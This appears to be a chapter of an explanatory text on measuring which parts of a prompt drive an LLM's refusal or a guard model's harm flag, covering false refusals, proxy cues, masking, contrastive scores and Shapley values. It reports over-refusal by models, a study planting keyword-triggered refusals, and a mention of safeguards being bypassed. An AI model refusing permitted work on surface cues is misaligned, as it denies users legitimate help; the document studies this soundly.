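# Checking which parts of the input a refusal or harm flag depends on

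## What it means for a refusal to depend on a cue

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write policies on what the models should help with. They enforce these policies in two ways. The model may decline a request in its reply, which is a refusal. Or a guard model, a separate and usually smaller classifier, labels the user's prompt or the model's reply safe or unsafe. An "unsafe" label is a harm flag, and the surrounding system may then block the exchange or hand it to a weaker model. Both mechanisms make mistakes, and a common one is the false refusal, in which the model declines a request that the policy allows.

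*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as one asking how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights. Its harmful counterpart changes as little as possible, replacing the lights with a person. Almost any policy would want a model to answer the request about the lights and refuse the one about the person. But Qwen2-VL refused 40% of the 25 harmless requests of this type, while DeepSeek-R1 refused none.

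A refusal alone doesn't show that the verb caused it, even if the verb is the most obvious candidate. The model might react to the "how to" phrasing, to the oddity of the whole sentence, or to the verb only in combination with something else. Before measuring what the decision depends on, we need to be clear about what "depends" means.

### Where refusals and flags come from

A model that has only learned to predict text has no policy, so developers add one afterwards, largely by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example requests paired with the replies they want, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect people's judgements of the model's replies and adjust the model towards the replies people prefer.

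Neither method guarantees that the model learns the reason for a refusal. It may instead learn to rely on anything in the request that predicts the refusal. Alarming verbs predict it fairly well because they are more common in harmful requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how strengthening safety training to make a model reject more harmful prompts may also make it reject harmless look-alikes, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) produced this effect on purpose by attaching refusal statements in training only to harmful queries that contained one chosen keyword.

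Guard models learn in much the same way, from texts that people or other models have labelled according to written rules. The labels themselves can depend on surface cues. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had people and language models label the same conversations using the same detailed rulebook, then reviewed all 91 cases in which the human majority and the model majority disagreed about the user's intent. One recurring human error was to flag text that looked harmful, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the rulebook's criteria. A guard model trained on labels like these could match them perfectly and still have learned to flag text that looks harmful rather than text that meets the criteria.

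### Reliance is a claim about what would happen

A decision depends on a cue if the decision changes when the cue changes and everything else relevant stays the same. A claim of dependence is therefore a claim about how the model would respond to other requests, which perhaps nobody has sent. If the refusal of the Christmas-lights request depends on "strangle", the same model would have answered a request with the same purpose and a different verb, such as how to sort out a tangled mess of Christmas lights. If the model refuses that request too, the original refusal did not depend on the verb.

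TheRequirement "everything else relevant" is important in this definition. Suppose someone replaces "strangle" with "comfort" in the request about the person, and the refusal disappears. The swap also removes the harmful purpose, so the result can't show whether the verb or the purpose mattered. In the request about the lights, the purpose is harmless before and after the swap, which is why harmless look-alikes are so useful for testing words. Comparing the request about the lights with the one about the person is also ambiguous, because a model could get both right by reacting to "strangle" near "person", without recognising an intention to hurt someone.

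A refusal's dependence on a cue is also specific to a model and a range of requests. A single word may lead the model to refuse a borderline request but make no difference for a blatantly harmful one.

Reliance on a cue is different from a correlation in the training data. Suppose nine in ten training requests containing "strangle" are harmful. Counting the requests is enough to establish this, without running the model. The model may well have learned to rely on the word, but the count doesn't show whether it did. Finding the information inside the model doesn't establish reliance either. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) discusses probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal activity. A probe can be perfectly accurate even when the model doesn't use the property to produce its output.

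Whether a cue seems like a good reason to refuse is a separate question from whether the refusal depends on it. Most readers would understand hesitation over the word "strangle", but few would accept the layout of the prompt as a reason. Nothing in training makes the model follow the same distinction. Its refusal may depend on a feature no person would think to mention, and the feature everyone points to may have no effect.

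These claims need to be tested separately because they require different evidence. Counting cases in the data shows whether the cue correlates with refusal, and surveying readers shows whether they think it is a sensible reason to refuse. Changing the cue in the input tests whether the model relies on it, and is the only one of the three methods that gives evidence about what the model does.

### The policy settles what should count

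After finding out what a decision relies on, someone still has to judge whether it should rely on that. The intended cue is the information that should decide the case under the policy. A proxy is a surface feature that often accompanies the intended cue but should not decide the case. In the request about the lights, the intended cue under most policies is an intention to hurt someone, and the verb is a proxy.

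Some policies, though, cover harmful content regardless of the user's intention. Berlin and Swanda label each conversation separately for intent, meaning an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and for content, meaning harmful material that actually appears. A user who asks a chatbot to draft a defamatory message about a coworker shows harmful intent even if the chatbot declines. A user who asks for a summary of a public forum thread shows no harmful intent, but the summary may contain harassing material if people in the thread were organising abuse. When both labels are positive, a safeguard has usually failed. Conversations with two negative labels are clean, and they include harmless discussion of harmful topics.

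Which label matters depends on who is using the guard model. The operator of a consumer chatbot may only need to keep harmful material from reaching the user. A company's security team may want a record of every malicious attempt, including those the model refused. The same flag on the forum summary would therefore depend on the right cue for the chatbot operator but the wrong one for the security team.

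A policy can have an agreed aim and still not settle which cue a refusal or flag should depend on. Berlin and Swanda had one model apply several definitions of non-violent crime to the same conversations. Depending on the pair of definitions compared, the resulting labels differed on 209 to 587 conversations per 1,000. For hate speech, where most definitions are based on attacks against protected characteristics, the range was 3 to 20. An analyst who calls a feature a proxy for non-violent crime before fixing a definition is largely expressing a preference among definitions.

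Sometimes the cue a refusal is meant to depend on isn't in the text. In describing the cybersecurity guard models of its Claude Fable 5, the developer Anthropic lists exploit development and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses) among activities whose legitimacy depends on who does the work and under what authorisation. A hired tester and an attacker could send the same prompt. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as of October 2026, approved organisations may use certain models for offensive testing that the safeguards may block for others, though requests with stated malicious intent are off limits to everyone. Analysing the words in a prompt can't reveal whether the account is approved. A refusal can also frustrate an honest tester without being a false refusal, if the policy withholds that help from unapproved accounts.

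### When a word is evidence and when it is a proxy

The word "strangle" still matters, because it is part of what makes the request about the person harmful, and a model that ignored it would judge violence poorly. The problem arises when the word triggers a refusal or harm flag regardless of the rest of the sentence.

The same Anthropic policy prohibits developing malware but lists reverse engineering of malware, which defenders do to understand an attack, as benign. The word "malware" is good evidence that a request concerns security, and it narrows down which rules apply, but it doesn't establish whether the request is prohibited. A classifier that flags every request containing the word would be right about the malware developer and wrong about the analyst, in both cases because of the word alone. So a classifier can score well on harmful requests while relying entirely on a proxy. Testing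 it on harmless requests that contain the proxy and harmful ones that lack it reveals this reliance.

### Why both kinds of error matter

A safeguard that relies on a proxy blocks legitimate requests that contain the proxy and lets through harmful requests that don't. Attackers therefore have a strong incentive to leave the proxy out. In biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Checking for alarming words would do little to stop them. Legitimate research can also look dangerous. For example, the development of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, involved isolating toxic components of snake venom.

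Making a model more cautious in general leads it to answer fewer unsafe prompts but refuse more safe ones. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 refused only 3.9% of safe prompts, fully or in part, but it also refused only 81.3% of unsafe ones. Qwen2-VL refused the largest share of both kinds, including 90.85% of the unsafe prompts. Getting a model to respond to a better cue could reduce both errors at once, which is the practical reason to find out what a refusal depends on.

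Fable 5's biology safeguards show the problem in a deployed product. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries, including ordinary questions from students and patients. A guard model, which the company calls a safety classifier, detected these queries and sent them to a less capable Claude model. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define allowed and blocked content to describe benign uses in detail, then used them to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In August, it reported that the update had cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in its testing. Drug development and other professional research that could also help someone make a weapon stayed blocked.

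The 85% figure measures how often the classifier fires. The classifier could have become better at separating a patient's question from a weapon-maker's, or it could simply fire less readily, and the figure doesn't show which. However, Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research content.

A classifier may flag a harmless request because it is set cautiously, with no faulty cue involved. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, as a "safety margin" against missing harmful ones. The announcement also reports that, after researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine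 coding and debugging. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement, in which a coding model is trained to refuse clearly malicious requests and automated monitors reroute suspicious traffic to a less capable model. It acknowledges that the monitors may occasionally flag activity unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Attribution, masking and faithfulness

Developers can use attribution to estimate how much each part of a blocked request contributed to the decision. For the request about the lights, an attribution method would give separate scores to "strangle", "tangled", "Christmas" and every other word, and a large positive score would mean that the word pushed towards refusal. Because every word gets a score, including ones that an analyst would never have thought to test, nobody has to guess in advance which words mattered. The scores are still estimates, and different methods can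 produce different scores for the same refusal.

The most direct way to measure a word's contribution to a refusal is masking, which means deleting, hiding or replacing the word, then running the model again to see how much the refusal weakens. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), for example, replaces one piece of the prompt at a time with a neutral placeholder and measures how much the likelihood of the model's refusal changes. Madsen and colleagues object that common replacements, such as random words or arbitrary masks, are unlike anything in the model's training data, so the measured change may reflect how the model handles strange text more than the role of the missing word. They propose training the model on masked text from the start, but this doesn't help anyone examining an existing model.

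Whether to believe a set of scores depends on their faithfulness, which is how well they match the measured effects of changing the input. Plausibility is how well they match what people think should matter. The distinction goes back to a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, who defined faithfulness more broadly, as accuracy about the model's true reasoning process. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their view that faithfulness comes in degrees. The narrower definition used here is testable, and it is close to the principle in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. However, the test result depends on which changes the analyst tries, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that tests of faithfulness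 rest on different assumptions.

Plausible scores are especially likely to mislead when analyzing refusals, because the analyst usually suspects a particular cue before the analysis begins. If the scores put nearly all the weight on "strangle", almost everyone will find them convincing. But if the model still refuses after someone replaces the verb with a harmless one, the scores were wrong. A heavy score on the question mark would look like a bug in the method, but it might be accurate.

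## Choosing the decision, the score and the inputs to be explained

To explain a refusal, an analyst first has to find out which system produced it. The provider's classifier may have stopped the request, the model may have written a refusal, or a filter may have withheld a finished reply. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 test prompts to six commercial models and used the returned status codes to tell these cases apart. With Claude Opus 5, the provider's classifier stopped 794 prompts and the model refused 790. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the classifier stopped none. About half of Opus 5's refusals therefore came from the classifier, and analysing the model would not explain them.

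If the model did write the refusal, "which words caused it?" can still mean several things. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In the reply "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", the words "I'm sorry, but I can't" make "help" likely almost regardless of what the user asked. An attribution method that gives those words most of the credit for "help" is correct, but it reveals very little about why the model refused.

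Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, calls the resulting mistake the self-attribution fallacy. It means using the credit assigned to the model's own earlier words to draw conclusions about the prompt. In Nguyen's example, someone investigating a false statement in a summary finds most of the credit on the summary's preceding words and wrongly concludes that the source document played no part. With a refusal, the same mistake would be to conclude that the model refuses regardless of the request.

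Nguyen also measured how much attribution goes to the model's own words. A small model, OLMoE-1B-7B, answered 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset in up to 16 tokens each. For each generated token, Nguyen scored the inputs with Integrated Gradients, a method based on how sensitive the output is to each input. On average, 29% of the attribution went to the answer so far, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and 36% to the chat template (the markers that separate the turns of a conversation).

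Preventing the model's own words from receiving credit also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one (1 would mean the same order), and nearly half of the top five tokens changed. These results all come from short factual answers. Nguyen didn't test refusals, where the stock wording might draw even more credit to the model's own words.

### Five choices that define the question

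Nguyen's remedy is to state an Attribution Contract before interpreting any scores. It specifies the output, the score, the inputs eligible for credit, what stays fixed, and the process that generated the output.

For a refusal, the output to be explained could be the first token, the word "can't", the entire reply, or the fact that the model refused, whatever the wording. A change to the prompt might turn "I'm sorry, but I can't" into "I won't", which matters when explaining the wording but not when explaining the decision to refuse.

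The score is the number used to represent the output, and even a single token can be scored in several ways. A model gives every candidate token a raw number, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Analysts often use the logarithm of the probability. Nguyen computed attributions for all three and compared the resulting rankings of prompt tokens. The correlation was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability.

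The last figure results from the way Integrated Gradients combines sensitivities from many points between a blank input and the real one. A probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together, but using the probability gives more weight to points where the token is already likely. Masking one word at a time avoids this disagreement between the two, since the word whose removal lowers the probability most also lowers its logarithm most. The logit can still give a different order, because removing a word may raise the logit of "sorry" but raise its competitors' logits even more, making "sorry" less likely.

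The analysis can find causes only among the inputs it scores. If it scores only the words of the request, every word will get a score even when the refusal depends on the chat template, and the scores won't show that the template mattered. *DeShortcut-Align* scores each word under three versions of the template and averages the results. This is sensible when looking for trigger words, but averaging would hide a dependence on the template, which the paper tests separately.

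Inputs the analyst holds fixed keep their actual values but can't receive credit. For a refusal, these might include the system prompt, earlier turns of the conversation and the part of the reply already written. The choice of which inputs to hold fixed also determines how to check the scores. Nguyen's rule is to change only the eligible inputs and recompute the score of the *original* output, because letting the model write a new reply tests something different. However, reliance depends on whether the model would still refuse after the change, so an analyst who follows this rule still needs new replies before claiming that the refusal relies on a word.

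The scores that make sense depend on how the model generates its output. The simplest case is a guard model that gives its verdict in one step. A chat model writes from left to right, and a reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it replies. A diffusion language model fills in a whole passage over several rounds in no fixed order, so it may have no meaningful "first token" to score.

### Scoring a guard's verdict

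Many guard models answer with the word "safe" or "unsafe". For these models, the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe" is a better score than the logit of "unsafe" alone, because it shows which verdict is more likely and by how much. The difference is also more informative than the probability when the guard is confident. If removing a word lowers the probability of "unsafe" from 0.999 to 0.99, the probability changes by less than 0.01, but the odds of a flag fall to about a tenth of what they were, from 999:1 to 99:1.

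An unsafe probability of 0.9 means different things for different guards. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured the gap between guards' stated confidence and how often they were right. Across seven benchmarks, the gap averaged 9.5 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 8B and 25.8 for Granite Guardian 3.0 2B. A guard can also give a high score to an input that contains no request. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), many guards of the time confidently flagged an input that consisted only of the word "unsafe".

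### Scoring the start of a refusal

For a refusal that the model wrote itself, the score that takes the least compute is the probability of a typical first token, which needs one run of the model and no generated text. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the token "I" for Llama-3.1-8B. On questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, "I" opened the large majority of that model's refusals and almost none of its answers, which most often began with "The" or "To". But a helpful reply to a request for advice might begin "I'd suggest", and this score would count it as a refusal.

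A contrastive score reduces this problem by asking why the model refused *rather than* complied. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) adapted three attribution methods to questions of this form. Its example is a model that continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution usually credits the word just before the blank, which fits "crying" and "walking" equally well. Asking why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying" gives a more specific answer. For refusals, a contrastive score could be

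$$s(x) = \log \sum_{r \in R} p(r \mid x) - \log \sum_{c \in C} p(c \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $R$ is a list of tokens that open refusals and $C$ is a list of tokens that open helpful replies. A positive score means that a listed refusal opening is more likely than a listed helpful one.

The score depends on which tokens are listed as refusal or compliance. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses eight tokens for each, including "Sorry" and "cannot" for refusal and "Sure" and "Here" for compliance. It also lists "I" as a refusal token, so a helpful reply that opens with "I'd suggest" would still count toward refusal. *Steering to Say No* (2026), which studies models that also accept images, compares refusal tokens with every other token, so it needs no list of helpful openings. But any refusal opening missing from its list counts as compliance.

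A first token may also come too early to show the decision. In the saved refusals that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined closely, "sorry" was the third token, and "cannot" or its equivalent was the seventh. Longer phrases help somewhat. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds up the probabilities of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot" and "It is not ethical". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses only "I can't", which accounted for about 88% of refusals in its dataset of 11,000 labelled replies from Llama-3.2-3B. Even so, the phrase's log-probability separated refused from answered prompts only moderately well, scoring 0.764 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

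### Scoring a whole recorded refusal

Another option is to save the model's actual refusal and measure how likely each of its tokens is under the original and altered prompts. *DeShortcut-Align* averages the change in log-probability over all the refusal's tokens. This requires no list of refusal openings and no random sampling. A 30-token request takes 31 runs of the model, one for the original and one for each version with one token masked.

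The average can obscure the decision, though, because once the model has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", the rest is nearly certain under any prompt, and those later tokens count as much as the early ones. The score also depends on the exact wording. If the model replied "I can't help you strangle anything," masking "strangle" in the request would make that sentence much less likely, even if the model would still have refused in other words. *DeShortcut-Align* also discards the sign of the change. An explanation of a single refusal should keep it, because without it a word that made the refusal less likely can rank as high as one that caused it.

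### Counting refusals in fresh replies

The most direct score is the refusal rate, which is how often the model refuses when sent the same prompt many times. One reply isn't enough, because models usually choose tokens partly at random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice is). The decision changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the overall verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature one.

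Larsen recommends one reply per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Those numbers are for deciding whether a model generally refuses a prompt. Measuring the effect of one word takes far more replies. If the true refusal rate is 50%, an estimate from 20 replies has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so 20 replies can't reliably detect a word that shifts the rate by 10 points. Even 20 replies for each of 30 masked prompts means generating and judging 600 replies. A practical compromise is to rank the words with a score that takes little compute, then generate fresh replies only for the few at the top.

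Fresh replies are also the best way to catch refusals that come late or cover only part of the request. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026, *You Shouldn't Have Asked*) collected replies from 16 models to 200 harmful prompts and found full compliance in 17% of replies and partial compliance in 4%. Some replies discussed the request at length before declining, and others didn't explicitly refuse but still didn't provide what the user wanted. Some also stated a refusal and then answered anyway, so the researchers judged each reply by what it provided.

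Scoring replies by their openings can overcount or undercount refusals. In Jordan's tests, matching common refusal openings gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while judges who read the replies put it at 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, matching gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, because the model tended to open its refusals conversationally.

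Partial replies need their own label. In Larsen's tests, 14.4% of Gemma 3 12B's replies gave limited information with caveats. If an analyst counts these as refusals, a word will seem to have no effect even when removing it changes a flat refusal into a partial reply.

### When the model reasons first

A first-token score is especially misleading for reasoning models. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled two DeepSeek-R1 models' replies to harmful requests and found that the vast majority began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. The analyst can instead score the first token after the reasoning, but then has to decide what to do with the reasoning.

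By the time a reasoning model starts its reply, its reasoning may have already determined whether it will refuse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four models reason through each of 1,946 prompts five separate times, then write five replies from each piece of reasoning. They scored how far each reply complied, from 0 to 1. For GPT-OSS-20B, the scores barely differed among replies that shared the same reasoning, with an average standard deviation of 0.003.

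In a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a single sentence of reasoning could decide whether the model refused. On one prompt about identity theft, the model refused in all 15 continuations when its reasoning began by noting that someone was asking how to commit it. When the reasoning began by "trying to figure out" how someone might do it, the model complied almost fully. Yamaguchi and colleagues had picked prompts on which the reasoning made an unusually large difference, so most refusals are probably less sensitive to a single sentence.

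Suppose a reasoning model refuses the request about the Christmas lights, and its reasoning contains the sentence "The user wants to strangle something, so I must refuse." If the analyst masks "strangle" in the request but leaves the reasoning unchanged, the model will probably still refuse, and the word will get a score near zero. That score is correct for the word's *direct* effect, given that the reasoning already repeats the word. To learn whether the model would have refused without the word, the analyst has to let the model generate new reasoning from the masked request. *DeShortcut-Align* holds the reasoning fixed, so its scores measure only direct effects.

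Results can differ greatly depending on whether the original reasoning is kept or the model writes new reasoning. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) altered a reasoning model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse 100 harmful requests. This overturned 39% of the refusals when they kept the original reasoning and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning with the same alteration in place. They also found that matching stock phrases identified only 36% of the model's refusals in a hand-labelled sample, so new replies from a reasoning model need a more accurate check than phrase matching.

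Moving a model's written reasoning from one prompt to another can show how much of a word's effect passes through that reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, then moved its reasoning into the same questions without the hint. The more of the reasoning they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, although the reasoning never mentioned the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) likewise found that unmentioned hints affected answers partly through the written reasoning. An effect through the reasoning does not establish that the reasoning is a truthful account of the decision.

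The same swap works for a refusal. The analyst collects the model's reasoning for the request with and without "strangle", then pairs each kind of reasoning with each version of the request. Changing only the request shows the word's direct effect, changing only the reasoning shows the effect that passes through the reasoning, and changing both shows the total. The two effects needn't add up to the total, because the word's direct effect may depend on which reasoning accompanies it. Each combination also needs several samples of reasoning, since a single sample may be unrepresentative.

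An alternative that takes less compute is to trace credit backwards. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that common methods add up the prompt's direct credit for each output token and discard the credit that went to earlier generated text. Their method passes that credit back to the prompt. If half the credit for a refusal goes to one sentence of reasoning, and 80% of the credit for that sentence goes to "strangle", the word receives 40% by that route. In the request about the lights, "Christmas" may well have pushed the model towards helping, but this method could not show that because it sets negative contributions to zero.

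### A specification for one refusal

Suppose a chat model that doesn't write out its reasoning is asked "How do I strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights?" and replies "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." An analyst who wants to find out which words led the model to refuse rather than help could write down the following before computing anything.

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Decision | The model's own written refusal, after checking the status code for a block by the provider |
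| Output | The choice between refusing and helping at the start of the reply |
| Score | Log-probability of refusal openings minus log-probability of helpful openings, using lists drawn from the model's own judged replies to similar requests |
| Held fixed | System prompt and chat template; no earlier turns |
| Process | Left-to-right generation without written reasoning; score read at the first token of the reply |
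| Eligible inputs | Every word and punctuation mark in the request |
| Check | 20 fresh replies to the original and 20 to a version without the top-scoring word, each judged as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer |

Twenty replies per version will show a change from almost certain refusal to almost certain help, but not a small shift. Testing whether the chat template contributed would require a second specification, in which the request is held fixed and the template can be assigned credit.

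## Computing how much each word contributes

The simplest way to score every word of a request is leave-one-out masking, in which the analyst masks one word at a time and computes the refusal score again. If $s(x)$ is the score of the full request and $s(x_{\setminus i})$ is the score with word $i$ masked, the word's attribution score is

$$a_i = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Suppose the request about the Christmas lights has a contrastive score (log-probability of refusal openings minus that of helpful ones) of 2.0, and masking "strangle" lowers it to −1.5. The word's attribution score is the difference, 3.5. Because the contrastive score is now negative, the model favours the listed helpful openings when "strangle" is masked. A negative attribution score means that a word pushed the model towards helping, as "Christmas" may well do here.

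The request has ten words and a question mark, so leave-one-out takes 12 runs of the model, including one for the original. In general, $n$ words and punctuation marks take $n + 1$ runs. The analyst needs only the model's score, so the method works on a commercial guard that returns an unsafe probability. It also works on a chat model that returns only text, but then the analyst has to use the refusal rate as the score and collect many replies to each of the 12 versions. The result also depends on what the analyst replaces the masked word with.

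*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) proposed erasing words or parts of a network's internal activity as a general way to interpret language models. It emphasized erasures that improve a model's decision, because they show what the model wrongly focuses on. In a false refusal, this would be the word whose removal gets the request answered.

*Sequential Interpretability* (2020) ranks a feature over a whole set of texts by dividing each change in score by the original score and averaging the results. This is risky for refusals because the score is a negative log-probability, which is close to zero when the model is confident. A trivial change to one confident refusal can therefore outweigh large changes in other texts. Averaging the changes without dividing them avoids this problem.

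### The Token Sensitivity Score

*DeShortcut-Align* adapts leave-one-out to refusals by model developers' usual suspects, reasoning models trained to be safe. Its Token Sensitivity Score for word $x_i$ under chat template $m$ is

$$\mathrm{TSS}_m(x_i) = \left| \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{t \in A} \left( \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{X}_m^{(i)}, c, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid X_m, c, y_{<t}) \right) \right|.$$

Here $X_m$ is the request in its template, $\tilde{X}_m^{(i)}$ is the same input with word $i$ masked, $c$ is the model's recorded reasoning, $A$ is the set of token positions in the recorded refusal, and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. The formula measures how much masking the word changes the average log-probability of the tokens in that refusal. The final score is the average over three versions of the template, so the request about the lights would take 36 runs.

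The vertical bars discard the direction of the change. Suppose a model refuses to describe a strangling for a novel. Masking "strangling" lowers the average log-probability of the refusal by 0.6 and masking "novel" raises it by 0.6, but both words get a score of 0.6. The formula also takes the absolute value before averaging over templates, so a word that pushes towards refusal under one template and away from it under another can still score highly. Removing the bars fixes both problems and requires no extra computation.

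*DeShortcut-Align* computes the score on harmful requests, where masking a word such as "strangle" can also remove the harmful purpose. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model uses the word as a proxy for harm, so the paper treats high-scoring words only as candidates for shortcuts. It has another language model write harmless requests that keep those words, then trains the original model to answer them. A refusal of one of these requests is much better evidence of a proxy than the original score.

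### Two guards with the same verdict

Leave-one-out can also fail when two cues are redundant. For example, two hypothetical guards classify prompts that may contain an alarming keyword, $K$, and a phrase stating harmful intent, $I$. Each guard flags a prompt when it assigns an unsafe probability above 0.5.

| Cues in the prompt | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $K$ only | 0.85 | 0.05 |
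| $I$ only | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both guards flag a prompt that contains both cues, with probability 0.90. Masking $K$ lowers guard A's probability to 0.85, so $K$ contributes 0.05. It lowers guard B's probability to 0.05, so $K$ contributes 0.85. Masking $I$ instead gives the same figures.

Guard A flags harmless prompts because of a keyword. Given a harmless prompt that contains $K$ but not $I$, it returns 0.85 and flags the prompt, while guard B returns 0.05. An analyst looking for this fault would probably suspect guard B instead of guard A.

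The leave-one-out scores are nevertheless correct for the harmful prompt they describe. When $K$ is removed, guard A still reacts to $I$, but guard B no longer flags anything. Guard B's high score also points to a weakness, since an attacker could get past it by stating the same intent without the keyword. The mistake is using these scores to infer the effect of adding $K$ to a harmless prompt.

### Shapley values

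Leave-one-out gives $K$ a low score for guard A because it removes $K$ only while $I$ is present and can substitute for it. Shapley values also count what $K$ adds when $I$ is absent. If the prompt is built up from nothing, one cue at a time, the Shapley value of $K$ is the average rise in the guard's score when $K$ is added, taken over all possible orders.

Two cues can be added in only two orders. For guard A, $K$ adds 0.80 if it comes first (0.85 − 0.05) and 0.05 if it comes second (0.90 − 0.85), which averages to 0.425. For guard B, $K$ adds nothing if it comes first and 0.85 if it comes second, which also averages to 0.425. The same calculation gives $I$ 0.425 for both guards.

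So Shapley values recover guard A's reliance on $K$, which leave-one-out almost missed, but they can't distinguish it from guard B's behaviour. For $n$ words, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right],$$

where $N$ is the set of all the words, $S$ is a set that leaves out word $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the chance that exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$ in a random order. Leave-one-out keeps only the term in which every other word is already present, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out.

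The formula comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants, and proved that no other rule satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable participants must get equal shares, and a participant who never makes a difference must get nothing. Finally, the shares for a weighted sum of two games must be the same weighted sum of the shares for each game. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) applied the idea to machine learning under the name SHAP.

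Two of those conditions are enough to explain the tie between the guards. In each guard, $K$ and $I$ are interchangeable and together raise the score by 0.85, so each must get half of that increase. Any other method that satisfies these two conditions will produce the same tie.

The analyst can break the tie by scoring the *pair* of cues separately with the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, an extension that Sarpong and Commey describe. With two cues, each cue gets credit for what it adds by itself, and the pair gets the remainder. In guard A, each cue gets 0.80 and the pair gets −0.75, because the cues largely duplicate each other. In guard B, each cue gets zero and the pair gets the full 0.85. But if the analyst already suspects $K$, running the guard once on a harmless prompt containing it takes much less computation.

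Shapley values are more useful when nobody knows in advance which parts of the input matter. *TracLLM* (2025), a method for finding the passages in a long input that led to an output, considers two extreme cases. In one, any single relevant passage is enough to produce the output, as either cue is for guard A. In the other, the model produces the output only if all the relevant passages are present, as with guard B. The paper proves that a group containing a relevant passage gets a positive Shapley value in both cases. Leave-one-out would give every relevant passage a score of zero in the first case if there were two or more of them.

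### Making Shapley values affordable

An exact calculation needs the score for every possible combination of words, so a request with $n$ words takes $2^n$ runs. The request about the lights has 11 parts, counting the question mark, so it would take 2,048 runs. A 20-word request would take more than a million, and a 30-word request more than a billion. Sarpong and Commey treat exact calculation as generally infeasible for more than 20 words.

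One solution is to sample random orders instead of trying them all. Each order of the 11 parts requires ten new runs, because the empty and full versions are the same every time, so 100 orders take 1,002 runs. Sampling is hardly worthwhile for such a short request, because the exact answer takes only about twice as many runs. For 30 words, 100 orders take 2,902 runs, far fewer than the exact answer would need.

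The estimates improve slowly as more orders are sampled. Suppose a word behaves like $K$ in guard A, adding 0.80 in half of the orders and 0.05 in the other half. With 100 random orders, its estimated value has a standard error of about 0.04, and halving that error takes 400 orders. An error of 0.04 is small enough to find a word with a value of 0.425, but too large to rank words whose values differ by 0.02.

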